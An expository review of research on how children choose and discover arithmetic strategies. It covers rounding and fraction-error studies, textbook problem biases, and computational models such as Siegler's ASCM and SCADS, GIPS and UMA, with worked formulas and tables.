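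A letter on the screen showed the child which way to start rounding. After one second the problem changed colour, and the child could keep rounding that way or switch. Ardiale and Lemaire compared how often children switched away from the poorer strategy and from the better one. The table gives the difference between these two rates in percentage points. On clear problems, both numbers are closer to the ten below, or both are closer to the ten above. On mixed problems, one is closer to the ten below and the other to the ten above.

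| | Clear problems, such as 21+34 | Mixed problems, such as 32+56 |
|---|---|---|
| Third grade | 33 | 9 |
| Fifth grade | 57 | 26 |
| Seventh grade | 91 | 54 |

A child who switched at random would score zero, and third graders came close to that on mixed problems. They switched away from rounding up more often than from rounding down (50% against 35%), so they seem to have avoided the harder strategy more than the worse one. Across all ages, when children started a mixed problem with the poorer strategy, they stuck with it 42% of the time. They might do so more often in class, where no colour change reminds them that they can switch.

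In ordinary arithmetic, an observer can't usually see the moment when a child stops trying to remember and starts to count. *Uncovering Latent Cognitive, Metacognitive, and Neural Bases of Problem-Solving Deficits in Children* estimates it statistically for 63 children aged 8 to 10 in Singapore, of whom 27 had dyscalculia, a persistent difficulty with arithmetic. The children judged whether equations such as 5+3=7 were correct. The statistical model assumes that a child always tries retrieval first and may then switch to counting or decomposition. Each strategy should produce its own pattern of times and errors, from which the researchers calculated how likely it was that the child had used it on a given trial. The time at which child $i$ decides whether to give up on retrieval for problem $k$ is

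$$\xi_{ik} = \gamma_i + \omega_i \eta_k$$

Here $\eta_k$ is how easy the answer is to remember, $\gamma_i$ is the child's baseline switching time, and $\omega_i$ is how much the child adjusts that time to the problem. A child with a large $\omega_i$ quickly gives up trying to remember the answer to 8+6 but keeps trying for 2+3.

Children with dyscalculia used the three strategies in about the same proportions as the other children, but less efficiently. Their baseline switching time was about 1.1 standard deviations longer, and they adjusted to the problem about 1.8 standard deviations less. There was weaker evidence that their choices were also less suited to their own retrieval skill. If these estimates are right, counting how often children use each strategy would miss much of what goes wrong in dyscalculia.

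But nobody watched the children count or asked them how they had solved the problems. The statistical model treats all counting as the min strategy, so it would classify a child who counted from one as a slow user of the min strategy. Earlier studies that did observe or question children found that those with dyscalculia relied more on counting than their classmates did. The model's assumptions may therefore partly explain the equal proportions in the Singapore data.

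### Attending to the wrong information

A strategy with fewer steps can be harder for a child if it requires her to ignore information. Mata, von Helversen and Rieskamp (2011), in *When easy comes hard*, tested 50 children aged 9 to 10, 50 aged 11 to 12, and 50 adults on judgments that they could base on several pieces of evidence. The best strategy was to combine all the evidence in some settings and to use only the most dependable pieces in others. The youngest group found it harder to learn to use less information than to use more, while the older children and adults did not. Mata and colleagues attribute this to the younger children's weaker ability to attend selectively.

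Distraction can also worsen the choices of people who otherwise choose fairly well. In *How Disgust and Fear Influence Strategic Aspects of Arithmetic Performance in Children*, Lallement and Lemaire (2026) gave mixed rounding problems to 32 children aged 10 to 11 and 32 adolescents aged 14 to 15. Before each problem, participants looked for three seconds at a picture that was neutral (a car, for example), frightening (a snake) or disgusting (a clogged toilet). They chose the better way to round on 75.2% of problems after neutral pictures, 69.2% after disgusting ones and 68.5% after frightening ones. Guessing would give 50%. The drop was significant only in the second half of the session, when it was 10 to 13 percentage points, and it didn't differ significantly between the age groups.

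The unpleasant pictures may have changed what participants based their choices on. After neutral pictures, their success on a problem correlated with the difference between the errors that the two strategies would produce, which is the information they needed. After unpleasant pictures, it correlated with the size of the numbers, which didn't indicate the better strategy in this set of problems. Participants also rounded up more often after unpleasant pictures, on 62% of problems compared with 56%. Rounding up is the harder strategy, so they weren't just saving effort. But each correlation is based on only 32 problems, too few to be sure that the basis for their choices had changed.

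In a second experiment, Lallement and Lemaire told 64 other participants which way to round, so they only had to calculate. Unpleasant pictures slowed them by 0.3 to 0.4 seconds per problem, and this effect didn't grow significantly during the session. Tiredness might make people more vulnerable to distraction when they choose a strategy but not when they calculate, though the researchers didn't measure tiredness.

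## Computer simulations of how children choose

Children choose strategies that suit the numbers in a problem fairly well, but a five-year-old can't do this by working out how long each strategy would take before every sum, because that would take longer than the sum itself. Lieder and Griffiths (2017), in *Strategy Selection as Rational Metareasoning*, add that a solver who reasons about how to reason could do so endlessly.

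Since the 1980s, Siegler and his colleagues have written computer programs that choose strategies by simpler means. The programs solve the kinds of problems children solve, and the researchers compare the programs' choices, errors and solution times with the children's.

### Retrieving an answer

Siegler and Jeff Shrager published the first of these programs in 1984. It links each problem to several possible answers, some of them wrong. For example, it links 5+3 to 8 and, more weakly, to 6, 7 and 9. Siegler calls this set of links the problem's distribution of associations. A distribution is peaked if one answer has most of the strength, and flat if several answers share it.

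Siegler uses 2+1 as an example of a peaked distribution. The link to 3 has a strength of 0.80, and all the links together have a strength of 1.00. His example of a flat distribution is 3+5. The other strengths in this table are invented:

| Problem | Strength of the correct answer | Strengths of other answers |
|---|---|---|
| 2+1 | 0.80 | four answers with 0.05 each |
| 3+5 | 0.30 | 0.20 each for 7 and 9, 0.15 each for 5 and 6 |

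To retrieve an answer, the program draws one at random. If $A(p,a)$ is the strength of the link between problem $p$ and answer $a$, the probability of drawing that answer is

$$P(a \mid p) = \frac{A(p,a)}{\sum_{a'} A(p,a')}$$

The program states an answer it retrieves only if the answer's strength is above a threshold called the confidence criterion. Suppose the criterion is 0.25. On 2+1, the program retrieves 3 on 80% of its attempts and states it. On 3+5, it retrieves 8 on only 30% of its attempts, and the rest of the time it retrieves an answer that is too weak to state. It therefore counts more often on 3+5, although it never measures how hard a problem is.

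The criterion also affects accuracy. If it fell to 0.18, the program would start giving 7 and 9 as answers to 3+5. If it rose to 0.50, the program would always solve 3+5 by counting but could still answer 2+1 from memory. A very high criterion would produce something like the perfectionists of the previous section, who work out answers they could have remembered.

### Choosing by past results

The 1984 program always tried retrieval first. In the version that Siegler described in 1988, retrieval competes with the min strategy and counting from one. A strategy's record of speed and accuracy, on problem $p$ and on all problems, gives it a strength $S(s,p)$. The program then chooses in proportion to strength:

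$$P(s \mid p) = \frac{S(s,p)}{\sum_{s'} S(s',p)}$$

For a new problem, the program chooses a strategy using only the strategies' overall results. If it chooses retrieval but the retrieved answer fails the confidence criterion, it chooses again from all the strategies and continues until it has an answer to state.

If the program picks retrieval on half of its choices, then with the strengths in the table and a criterion of 0.25, it ends up answering from memory on 44% of trials with 2+1 and 23% of trials with 3+5. The difference should grow over time, because retrieval builds up a better record on 2+1.

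The program has no record for a strategy it has never used, so it would hardly ever choose one. Siegler therefore gave new strategies "novelty points", which add to their strength at first and disappear as the program records real results. He justified them with an observation he credits to Piaget, that people like to exercise new abilities. But the bonus must be small enough for the program to behave like the children who discovered the min strategy and then rarely used it.

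In 1995, Siegler and Christopher Shipley developed this version into ASCM, the Adaptive Strategy Choice Model. ASCM also records how well each strategy works on problems that share a feature, so experience with some problems can guide choices on similar ones.

### 9+1 and 5+5

Like young children, the program comes to rely more on the min strategy for 9+1 and more on counting from one for 5+5. Siegler programmed each count to be slower and more error-prone when the program starts from a number larger than one.

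Suppose each count takes 0.5 seconds and goes wrong 2% of the time when the program starts from one. When it starts from a larger number, each count takes 1.2 seconds and goes wrong 5% of the time. With these invented figures, the results are:

| | 9+1 | 5+5 |
|---|---|---|
| Min strategy | 1 count, 1.2 s, 5% errors | 5 counts, 6 s, 23% errors |
| Counting from one | 10 counts, 5 s, 18% errors | 10 counts, 5 s, 18% errors |

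The min strategy is better on 9+1, but counting from one is slightly better on 5+5. The program learns this by using both strategies on both problems. At first, the min strategy's good overall record may lead the program to use it on 5+5 as well, until the results on that problem make the program less likely to choose it there. Counting from one then becomes the most common strategy on 5+5 for a while, and retrieval later overtakes it.

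### How counting trains memory

Whenever the program states an answer, it strengthens the link between that answer and the problem. If it counts accurately, it keeps strengthening the link to the right answer, and the distribution becomes peaked. Retrieval then passes the confidence criterion more often. Since retrieval is also the fastest strategy, its record improves, and the program counts less. The program therefore stops using a backup strategy sooner if it carries out that strategy more accurately.

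This predicts that children who are good at backup strategies should also be good at retrieval. Siegler reports strong correlations of this kind in addition, subtraction and word identification. They fit the theory, but a child who is generally good at arithmetic might do well at both anyway.

Children's errors provide more specific evidence. A child who works out 8×4 by repeated addition may add one 4 too few or too many and get 28 or 36, or make a small addition error and get 33. These are also the most common kinds of errors when children retrieve answers to multiplication problems from memory, and when adults answer under time pressure. This pattern would be expected if mistakes in working out an answer leave traces in memory.

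A program can recover from early mistakes. In one simulation of multiplication, the program got 8×9 wrong on 8 of its first 10 attempts, but by the end of the learning phase it was right 99% of the time. Repeated addition had produced 72 more often than any other answer, so the link between 8×9 and 72 eventually became the strongest. This recovery depends on the errors varying, because a program that made the same mistake every time would learn the wrong answer. That problem matters more for the fraction and decimal procedures in the next section.

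### Rules for discovering strategies

ASCM can choose between strategies but can't invent new ones. In *Strategy Discovery as a Competitive Negotiation between Metacognitive and Associative Mechanisms*, Crowley, Shrager and Siegler (1997) argued that associations alone couldn't explain how children discover strategies. Children's behaviour varies a lot, as one would expect from associations, but children also avoid illegitimate ways of adding. The researchers therefore proposed adding a metacognitive system that monitors and changes the child's own strategies.

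*SCADS* (Shrager and Siegler, 1998) puts this idea into a program, the Strategy Choice And Discovery Simulation. The program adds three parts to ASCM, the first of which controls attention. Carrying out a new strategy correctly takes most of the program's attention, but a practised one takes less, which leaves some for seeking improvements.

The second part is two rules for changing a strategy. One deletes steps that repeat work. In the fullest form of counting from one, the last count goes over fingers the child has already counted, so this rule can lead to a single running count. The other rule applies when a strategy works better with its steps in a certain order. The program then creates a version that always uses that order, such as starting with the larger number.

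These rules can also produce bad strategies, such as counting the first number twice. The third part, the goal sketch filter, rejects them before the program tries them. It checks that a proposed strategy represents both numbers and includes both in the total. Counting the first number twice on 2+3 leaves out the 3, so the filter rejects it.

SCADS discovers the same strategies as children, in the same order, without trial and error and without first failing at a problem. It also uses a new strategy rarely at first and more often after challenging problems. But Hansen, McKenzie and McClelland point out in *Two Plus Three Is Five* (2014) that it moves from one strategy to the next much faster than the children did.

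### Interrupting one strategy with another

Siegler and Roberto Araya extended the program in 2005 to explain how second graders discover the shortcut on inversion problems such as 18+16−16. The new version, SCADS*, starts with procedures for adding and subtracting and the rule that a number minus itself is zero. At first, it always calculates from left to right.

With practice, calculating takes less attention, and SCADS* can interrupt it to choose another strategy. Attention becomes free gradually as the program works through a problem, so the first interruptions come late. On 18 + 16 − 16, the program first adds 18 and 16, then detects that the two 16s cancel and answers 18. Later, it interrupts the addition before finishing it. Eventually, it compares the last two numbers before calculating anything. The interruptions come earlier partly because attending to the right-hand side of one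 problem makes the program more likely to attend to it early on the next.

Siegler and Stern classified the children's behaviour into five strategies. Siegler reports that SCADS* produces all five patterns from only two strategies, calculating and the shortcut, and that the other three patterns come from interruptions at different moments. If children work the same way, counting the kinds of behaviour they show can overstate how many strategies they have.

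SCADS* also has to learn when the shortcut applies. It records various features of each problem, including irrelevant ones such as the colour of the type. For each feature $f$, it compares how often the strategy does unusually well when the feature is present and when it is absent:

$$D_f = P(\text{unusually good result} \mid f) - P(\text{unusually good result} \mid \text{not } f)$$

If this difference stays large for several trials, the program starts using the feature to choose strategies. For the shortcut, the useful feature is that the last two numbers are equal. Blocked practice gives the program no new information about what happens when those numbers differ, which may help explain why it then overused the shortcut, as the children did.

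Another formula determines when SCADS* can report a strategy. It multiplies the number of times the program has used the strategy by the average time the strategy takes, and the program can report the strategy only once the product passes a threshold. If the threshold is 10, a calculation that takes 12 seconds passes on its first use. A shortcut that takes 3 seconds passes on its fourth, so the program uses it three times without being able to report it.

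Siegler and Araya ran SCADS* 50 times with randomly varied settings, so that each run stood for a different child. It discovered the shortcut every time. The following table compares it with the children:

| | Children | SCADS* |
|---|---|---|
| Used the shortcut before reporting it | almost 90% | about 70% of runs |
| Unconscious shortcut on the three trials before the first reported use | 80% | 60% |
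| Unconscious shortcut in the whole experiment | 9% | 7% |

The program also went back to calculating at the start of new sessions. Siegler and Araya produced this behavior by making good strategies lose strength over time and poor ones gain it.

SCADS* reproduced all nine findings that Siegler lists from the experiment with children, and he concludes that its mechanisms are sufficient to produce this behaviour. This claim is fairly modest, because he and Araya designed the program to reproduce those findings and added several mechanisms to do so. Researchers could test the formula for reporting, for instance, by slowing down the shortcut and seeing whether children can then describe it sooner.

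### Can children do without the filter?

The goal sketch filter's explanation of why children avoid bad strategies depends on children already knowing what a good strategy must do. It is unclear where a child who is still learning to add would get that knowledge.

In 1991, Jones and VanLehn wrote GIPS, a program that needs no such knowledge. They compare the addition strategy it starts with to a song that has to be sung correctly. GIPS has 16 basic operations, each with conditions for carrying it out. It learns which conditions matter by trying operations early and checking whether the answer is still right.

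For example, GIPS starts by raising fingers on its simulated left hand and stops when its count reaches the first number. After many sums, it has recorded that the number of raised fingers always matches the count at that point. It then tries stopping when the number of raised fingers is right, without checking the count, and still gets correct answers, so it drops the condition about the count. As a side effect, it no longer resets the count before the second hand, so it counts straight through both numbers. Later, it tries treating the left hand as finished before raising any fingers. This also gives correct answers, and it starts counting from the first number. When it tries the same thing with the right hand, it gets wrong answers and drops the change.

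To get GIPS to start with the larger number, Jones and VanLehn made it fail on some trials when it counted the larger number second. They argue that the mismatch between the running count and the number of raised fingers would confuse a child in the same way.

GIPS shows that feedback on answers can replace a filter, and the children in Siegler and Jenkins's study did get such feedback. But GIPS has to try some bad procedures to reject them, and the researchers never saw the children use bad procedures. Jones and VanLehn also did not model how slowly children take up a new strategy. Children who were aware of having discovered the min strategy later used it on about 60% of the trials on which they counted, while the others used it on less than 10%. GIPS has no equivalent of awareness. In SCADS*, frequent use makes a strategy reportable. The percentages fit that account, but they would also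 fit if awareness made children use a strategy more.

Hansen and colleagues attribute the lack of bad strategies to what children already know. Their program learns by reinforcement, with one component choosing actions and another predicting how much reward will follow. It starts with the full counting method taught at school and a weak habit of continuing to count while raising fingers. On 2+3, after counting to 2, it sometimes continues out of habit with "3, 4, 5" instead of starting again at 1. This gives the right answer sooner, so the program becomes more likely to do it again.

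The program can also store the result of part of the procedure. Instead of counting out three fingers, it may put up three at once. Starting with the larger number then saves more time, and because quick rewards count for more than late ones, the program gradually shifts towards the min strategy. It does not need to choose a whole strategy in advance, since each strategy is a series of small choices.

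Over 100 runs, the program made errors on 13.4% of problems, compared with 15% for the children. The two rates aren't really comparable, because the program solved only sums up to 5, while the children also had harder problems such as 4+3. Hansen and colleagues did not find the program counting one number twice. On 13% of trials, it used a mixed strategy that no one had reported in children. Hansen and colleagues think observers may have mistaken this strategy for ordinary counting from one. The program also predicts that children who are just starting to use a single running count will sometimes count past the answer, which observers could check.

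The evidence on the filter is mixed. Siegler and Crowley showed the min strategy to children who didn't yet use it, and the children rated it above an incorrect strategy. This suggests children can judge a procedure before they try it. But *The application and development of an addition goal sketch* (2006), a study of 20 kindergartners, did not support the prediction that children with a goal sketch would recognise counting on as correct. Hansen and colleagues suggest their program could also evaluate unfamiliar strategies, by estimating how much reward each would lead to, but the researchers had not yet tested this.

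### The influence of teaching

Giles, Perfors and Mollica, in *Rational cascades in strategy discovery*, put more weight on what adults show children. Their model treats each strategy as a short program made from operations such as counting and comparing two numbers. It starts with a preference for simple programs and then favours those that are fast and accurate:

$$P(\text{strategy} \mid \text{experience}) \propto P(\text{strategy}) \times P(\text{experience} \mid \text{strategy})$$

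The first factor is larger for simpler strategies, and the second is larger for strategies that perform better. With only these two factors, the model doesn't behave like children. It skips counting from one, starts by counting on from the first number because this is the simplest method, and then moves to the min strategy.

Giles and colleagues therefore added a teaching phase, in which the model tries to reproduce the answers and solution times of a teacher who counts everything. After this phase, the model moves to the single running count, which is faster but still fits the teacher's behavior fairly well. It then moves to counting on from the first number, and finally to the min strategy. *A rational cascade from teaching explains strategy discovery in development* describes this as imitation followed by rational inference.

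The third step is a problem for the model. Jones and VanLehn report that only one child in Siegler and Jenkins's study counted on from the first number, and on only 6 trials. The model might still be right if most children pass through this stage very quickly, or skip it because they already have a habit of starting with the larger number.

Giles and colleagues also object that there is no evidence that children revise their strategies metacognitively, and that accounts that assume they do don't explain why practice should lead to change. The first objection is stronger, since many children can't describe a strategy they have just discovered. The second applies less well to SCADS, in which practice frees attention and changes the strengths of the strategies.

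### Choosing before remembering

In the 1984 program, a child finds out whether she knows an answer by trying to retrieve it. *To Calculate or Not to Calculate* (Schunn, Reder and colleagues, 1997) tested whether people instead decide whether to retrieve or calculate before they try, based on how familiar the problem looks.

Adults worked on two-digit multiplication problems and problems with an invented operation. They had 850 milliseconds to choose between retrieving the answer from memory and calculating it. If they chose retrieval, they had 1.4 seconds to begin their answer. If they chose calculation, they had 20 seconds and could use paper. A correct answer earned 50 points by retrieval and 5 by calculation, so participants had a good reason to try retrieval.

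Some problems came up many times, but on an average of five of every seven appearances, the screen went blank as soon as participants chose a strategy, before they could answer. The problems became familiar, but participants had little chance to learn the answers. If people choose a strategy by sensing whether an answer is starting to come to mind, these extra appearances shouldn't have made them choose retrieval more often.

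Once Schunn and colleagues took account of how long participants had seen each problem, whether they had usually been able to answer it made no difference to their choices. Overall, the 20 participants in the analysis chose well, and took less than 650 milliseconds on average. A feeling of familiarity is normally a good guide, because people usually answer the problems they see.

In the researchers' own model, the numbers in a problem activate a memory of the whole problem, which in turn activates the answer. Familiarity is therefore available before the answer is. The long-term strength of the memory depends on the times $t_i$ since each exposure:

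$$B = c \sum_i t_i^{-d}$$

where $c$ and $d$ are positive constants. Every exposure adds to the strength, and its contribution fades quickly at first and then more slowly.

The result is also hard to explain with Siegler's later programs. They choose a strategy before retrieving, but they base the choice on their records of how well each strategy has worked, and a problem that disappears before anyone can answer it adds nothing to those records. A programmer could add familiarity as another influence on choice without changing much else. The short deadline may also have made adults rely on familiarity more than children do when they have time to think.

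Rickard's model in *Bending the Power Law* (1997) similarly places the choice at the start of each trial, when retrieval competes with the first step of calculation and a person can carry out only one of them. In his experiments, adults practised an invented kind of arithmetic and were relying entirely on memory by about the 60th exposure to each problem. Their times followed a smooth learning curve within each strategy but not when he combined the two, so averages across strategies are misleading here too.

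### Trading accuracy against time

Siegler's programs favour strategies that have been fast and accurate, but they don't say how much accuracy is worth giving up for speed. Lieder and Griffiths define the value of using strategy $s$ on problem $p$ as

$$\text{VOC}(s,p) = \mathbb{E}\left[U(s,p) - \gamma\, T(s,p)\right]$$

VOC stands for "value of computation". $U$ is the value of the result, $T$ is the time the strategy takes, and $\gamma$ is the value of a unit of time. The best choice is the strategy with the highest expected value.

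Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one earns nothing, and each second spent loses $\gamma$ points. A child gets 95% right by counting, which takes 6 seconds, and 80% right by retrieval, which takes 2 seconds. Counting then earns $0.95 - 6\gamma$ points on average and retrieval earns $0.80 - 2\gamma$, so the child should count if $\gamma$ is below 0.0375. The same child could therefore be right to count in a test and to rely on memory in a race, where time matters more.

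People can't know these values in advance, so Lieder and Griffiths propose that people learn to predict them. Their model estimates a strategy's accuracy and time from features of the problem, such as the size of the numbers. It estimates the value of time from the reward it has earned per second. This makes the theory easier to test, because a researcher who could pick any value for $\gamma$ could make many choices look rational.

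The model also has an alternative to novelty points. Before each choice, it draws a random estimate of each strategy's value from the range consistent with its experience. This range is wide for a strategy it has hardly tried, so the draw is sometimes high and the model tries the strategy. As the model learns more, the range narrows and the model explores less.

To compare their account with SCADS, Lieder and Griffiths taught 100 adults two ways of sorting a list of numbers. One works well on short or nearly sorted lists, and the other is better for long lists in nearly reverse order. In training, participants sorted reversed lists of only 4, 8 or 16 numbers. They then chose a method for longer lists.

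Simulations of SCADS predicted that people would consistently fail to adapt their choices, even when the researchers gave SCADS categories designed for this task. Lieder and Griffiths's model predicted that most people would adapt. On the long reversed lists, participants chose the better method 82% of the time. Apparently they could use what they had learned from shorter lists to predict how well each method would work on longer ones.

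This is good evidence against choosing only by past results in fixed categories. However, the comparison was with SCADS, and SCADS* can learn which features matter, though it might not predict how sorting time grows with the length of a list. The participants were also adults choosing between two methods they had just learned, so the experiment doesn't show whether a five-year-old makes such predictions when she adds.

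### A small neural network

In 2025, Shrager and Roussel Rahman rebuilt the 1984 program as a neural network in *A Small Math Model*. The network represents numbers as lists of adjustable values, as language models do with words. The 1984 program started with links that imitated a child's experience of counting, but the new one learns to count and then to add, using either direct recall or finger-counting.

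For each sum, the network gives a probability to every possible answer. It measures its confidence by the entropy of these probabilities, which is low when one answer has most of the probability and high when several share it:

$$H = -\sum_a P(a)\log_2 P(a)$$

With the strengths from the first table, the entropy is about 1.1 bits for 2+1 and 2.3 bits for 3+5. Siegler's criterion depends only on the answer the program has drawn, while entropy depends on all the answers. If confidence is too low, the network counts on its fingers, one step at a time, and then uses the result to train its recall.

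The network can finger-count only as well as it can count. When Rahman and Shrager introduced addition too early, counting and addition interfered with each other, but further training soon overcame this. In every version, accuracy stayed level for a while and then rose quickly as finger-counting became more common. Finger-counting then declined, with a few temporary increases, until the network stopped using it and answered almost every sum correctly from memory.

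Early in training, the network's wrong answers to 3+4 included 3 and 4, the numbers in the problem, and 5, which comes next when counting "3, 4". It also gave 6, 8 and 9, as a child might after miscounting. After 50,000 training cycles, the network assigned nearly all the probability to 7.

The rise and fall of finger-counting looks like one of Siegler's waves, but the program uses only the numbers 1 to 5, which make 25 sums. A network can easily memorise 25 answers, so this one unsurprisingly stopped counting eventually. In the Melbourne study, about a third of third and fourth graders still often counted to solve single-digit sums. The network also has only one backup strategy for addition. Rahman and Shrager plan to add others that work better on some numbers than on others. The program will need these before anyone can test whether it treats 9+1 and 5+5 differently.

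## Evidence from textbooks and practice on why children pick wrong strategies

Choosing a bad strategy for adding whole numbers usually costs children time rather than the right answer, but with fractions it usually makes the answer wrong. To add 3/5 and 4/5, a child should add the numerators and keep the denominator, which gives 7/5. To multiply them, she should multiply both the numerators and the denominators, which gives 12/25. If she keeps the denominator when she multiplies, she gets 12/5, which is far too large.

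In a 2013 study of such errors by Siegler and Pyke, 120 sixth and eighth graders solved 16 fraction problems on paper, four for each operation. According to *The Sleep of Reason Produces Monsters*, a review by Siegler, Im and colleagues, the children got 52% of the problems right, and 91% of their errors were selection errors. Some children treated the tops and bottoms of the fractions as separate whole numbers, as in 3/5 + 2/3 = 5/8. Others used a procedure that belongs to another operation, as in 3/5 × 4/5 = 12/5.

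Many of these children knew the right procedure. The review reports that 65% of the children used different strategies on at least one pair of nearly identical problems, such as 3/5×1/5 and 3/5×4/5. (It also gives 65% as the share of mismatched pairs in which one strategy was right and the other wrong, so one figure may be an error.) The children were only slightly more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. They seem to have known both good and bad procedures and had no reliable way to tell them apart.

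### What the textbooks leave out

Whether the two denominators were equal made a large difference, and it worked in opposite directions for addition and multiplication. Braithwaite, Pyke and Siegler looked for an explanation in the fourth- to sixth-grade books of three popular American textbook series, where they counted the problems that children practise on. The table sets their counts for problems with two fractions beside the children's results:

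| | Textbook problems with equal denominators | Children correct, equal denominators | Children correct, unequal denominators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction | 50% | 80% | 55% |
| Multiplication | 4% (including division) | 37% | 58% |

The review gives the 37% and 58% figures for multiplication and division together, but *Towards a Unified Theory of Rational Number Arithmetic*, by Braithwaite, Sprague and Siegler, gives them for multiplication alone. The paper must be right, because the children solved only 20% of the division problems.

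Division doesn't follow the pattern. Textbooks rarely include division problems with equal denominators, but children did better on these than on other division problems, mainly because 36% of them solved 3/5÷1/5. A child can get this right by dividing across, since 3÷1 is 3 and 5÷5 is 1. Dividing across always gives the right answer, though Siegler and colleagues call it an incorrect strategy that happened to work here. It is awkward when the numbers don't divide evenly, as in 4/5÷3/5, which only 20% solved.

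Textbook writers have a good reason to start addition with equal denominators, which make the sum easier. Equal denominators don't make multiplication easier, so writers may not think to include them in multiplication problems. A child who works through these books will find that equal denominators nearly always go with adding or subtracting. The association is spurious, because equal denominators don't make the addition procedure correct.

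Teachers apparently don't correct the imbalance by setting other problems. In *Biased Problem Distributions in Assignments Parallel Those in Textbooks*, Tian, Leib and colleagues (2022) analysed the fraction and decimal problems that 14 teachers assigned over a school year. Five of the six imbalances known from textbooks also appeared in the assignments. Siegler and colleagues add that the problems teachers took from elsewhere were skewed in much the same way.

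### Do children notice the proportions?

No teacher tells children that equal denominators usually mean addition, so children might never notice the pattern. In *Children learn spurious associations in their math textbooks*, Braithwaite and Siegler (2018) tested whether sixth and eighth graders had noticed it. In one task, the children saw two numbers with a blank between them and chose the operation likely to go there. In the other, they saw an operation and filled in two numbers likely to go with it.

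The children's answers matched patterns in the textbooks. They chose addition or subtraction more often for two fractions with equal denominators, and multiplication or division more often for a whole number and a fraction. They also tended to write the fractions that textbooks use most, such as 3/4 and 7/8. The correlation between how often a fraction appeared in textbooks and how often children wrote it was 0.78.

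Babari, Rütsche and Schalk (2026) repeated and extended the study in *Learning spurious associations from mathematics textbooks* and also concluded that children learn these associations from their textbooks. In the plan for her doctoral project, *Investigating Instructions on Rational Number Arithmetic in Elementary School*, Babari proposed to replicate the finding with Swiss and German textbooks. If the published study followed that plan, the effect isn't limited to American textbooks.

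These results show that children know which numbers tend to go with which operations, but not that this knowledge affects how they calculate. A child could guess that a plus sign belongs between 3/5 and 2/5 and still multiply correctly when she sees a multiplication sign.

### The same pattern with decimals

In textbooks, 95% of decimal addition and subtraction problems have two decimals, as in 12.3+5.6, while 61% of multiplication and division problems pair a decimal with a whole number, as in 31×3.2. If practice matters, a whole number should make addition harder for children and multiplication easier. Braithwaite, Sprague and Siegler tested this with 92 sixth and eighth graders, who thought aloud as they solved 12 problems:

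| | Two decimals, same number of decimal places | Two decimals, different numbers of places | A whole number and a decimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 93% correct | 79% | 65% |
| Multiplication | 49% | 40% | 58% |

The researchers matched the multiplication problems for amount of calculation, so that including a whole number never reduced the work. Addition problems with a whole number did take less work, since 5.61+23 requires only one single-digit sum and 12.3+5.6 requires two, but children still found them the hardest. On 0.415+52, 28% answered 0.467, the result of lining up the last digits as if both were whole numbers. Across all 12 problems, 70% of errors came from procedures that suit another operation or another kind of number.

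### Choosing a rule by its associations

Braithwaite, Pyke and Siegler wrote a program called FARRA (Fraction Arithmetic Reflects Rules and Associations) to test whether textbook problems could lead an ordinary learner to make the children's errors. *A Unified Model of Arithmetic with Whole Numbers, Fractions, and Decimals* describes its successor, UMA, which Braithwaite and Siegler trained on 3,222 problems from one American textbook series, in the order a child would meet them from first to sixth grade.

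UMA stores its procedures as rules, each with a condition and an action. The condition of the rule for adding fractions requires the operation to be addition or subtraction. Without that requirement, the rule still gives 7/5 for 3/5+4/5, but UMA can also use it on 3/5×4/5, where it gives 12/5. Braithwaite and Siegler created UMA's wrong strategies by deleting parts of conditions in this way. They also created rules that produce execution errors, by deleting part of an action. One such rule changes the denominators in 3/5+1/4 to 20 but leaves the numerators alone, which gives 4/20.

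Each rule has a weight $w$ for every feature of a problem, such as the multiplication sign or equal denominators. When several rules could apply, UMA averages each rule's weights over the features of the problem. If problem $X$ has $n$ features, the activation of rule $j$ is

$$A(r_j \mid X) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in X} w_{ij}$$

UMA then draws a rule at random, with probabilities given by a formula called the softmax:

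$$P(r_j \mid X) = \frac{e^{\,g A(r_j \mid X)}}{\sum_k e^{\,g A(r_k \mid X)}}$$

The number $g$ determines how closely the choice follows the activations. If $g$ is zero, UMA picks each applicable rule with equal probability, and as $g$ grows, it picks the most active rule more often.

The weights of the fraction rules start at zero. After each practice problem, UMA changes the weights that connect the problem's features to the rules it used:

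$$\Delta w = 1 - err \times (0.5 + d)$$

Here $err$ is 0 if the answer was right and 1 if it was wrong, and $d$ is a number between 0 and 1 that varies from one simulated child to another. A right answer always adds 1. A wrong answer subtracts 0.4 if $d$ is 0.9 but adds 0.4 if $d$ is 0.1. So a simulated child with a low $d$ strengthens a procedure every time she uses it, even when the answer is wrong.

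As in plain RLVR, the update depends only on the final answer, so a well-chosen rule gets less credit if UMA then makes an arithmetic error.

### Working through 3/5 × 4/5

The following example uses invented weights and only two of UMA's rules, the correct one for multiplication and the addition rule with its condition deleted. Suppose $d$ is 0.5, so that wrong answers change nothing and each weight simply counts right answers. A simulated child has multiplied correctly on 60 problems, 3 of them with equal denominators. She has also used the altered addition rule correctly on 105 addition and subtraction problems, 66 of them with equal denominators. Her weights are then:

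| Feature | Multiplication rule | Addition rule with its condition deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplication sign | 60 | 0 |
| Two fractions | 60 | 105 |
| Equal denominators | 3 | 66 |
| Unequal denominators | 57 | 39 |

On 3/5×4/5, the multiplication rule has an activation of (60+60+3)/3 = 41, and the addition rule has (0+105+66)/3 = 57. If $g$ is 0.05, the probability that she multiplies correctly is

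$$\frac{e^{0.05 \times 41}}{e^{0.05 \times 41} + e^{0.05 \times 57}} \approx 0.31$$

On 3/5×1/4, the activations are 59 and 48, and the probability rises to 0.63. The child has never got a multiplication problem right with the addition rule, and the rule's weight for the multiplication sign is zero. But the sign is only one of three features in the average, and UMA has no mechanism for identifying it as the only one that matters.

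A child who chooses more consistently does worse on 3/5×4/5. If $g$ is 0.10, the highest value in Braithwaite and Siegler's simulations, she multiplies correctly only 17% of the time, because her choices follow her lopsided experience more closely.

More practice helps, especially on the missing type. If she correctly solves 50 more multiplication problems with unequal denominators, her chance on 3/5×4/5 (with $g$ back at 0.05) rises from 31% to 70%. If the 50 problems have equal denominators, it rises to 85%.

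### How closely the programs match children

UMA got 52.6% of Siegler and Pyke's problems right, almost the same as the children. Like the children, it was better at multiplying fractions with unequal denominators than with equal ones, although its difference (66% against 55%) was smaller. For every fraction problem, UMA's answers included the children's most common wrong answer. Of the trials that children got wrong, UMA could produce the child's answer on 72% for fractions and 61% for decimals.

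Braithwaite and Siegler wrote UMA's wrong rules by hand, and researchers had already described many of the errors, so UMA's ability to make them isn't surprising. The match between its error frequencies and the children's is more impressive, because UMA's frequencies depend on what it learned from the textbook. Across all the wrong answers to fraction problems, the two sets of frequencies had a correlation of 0.83.

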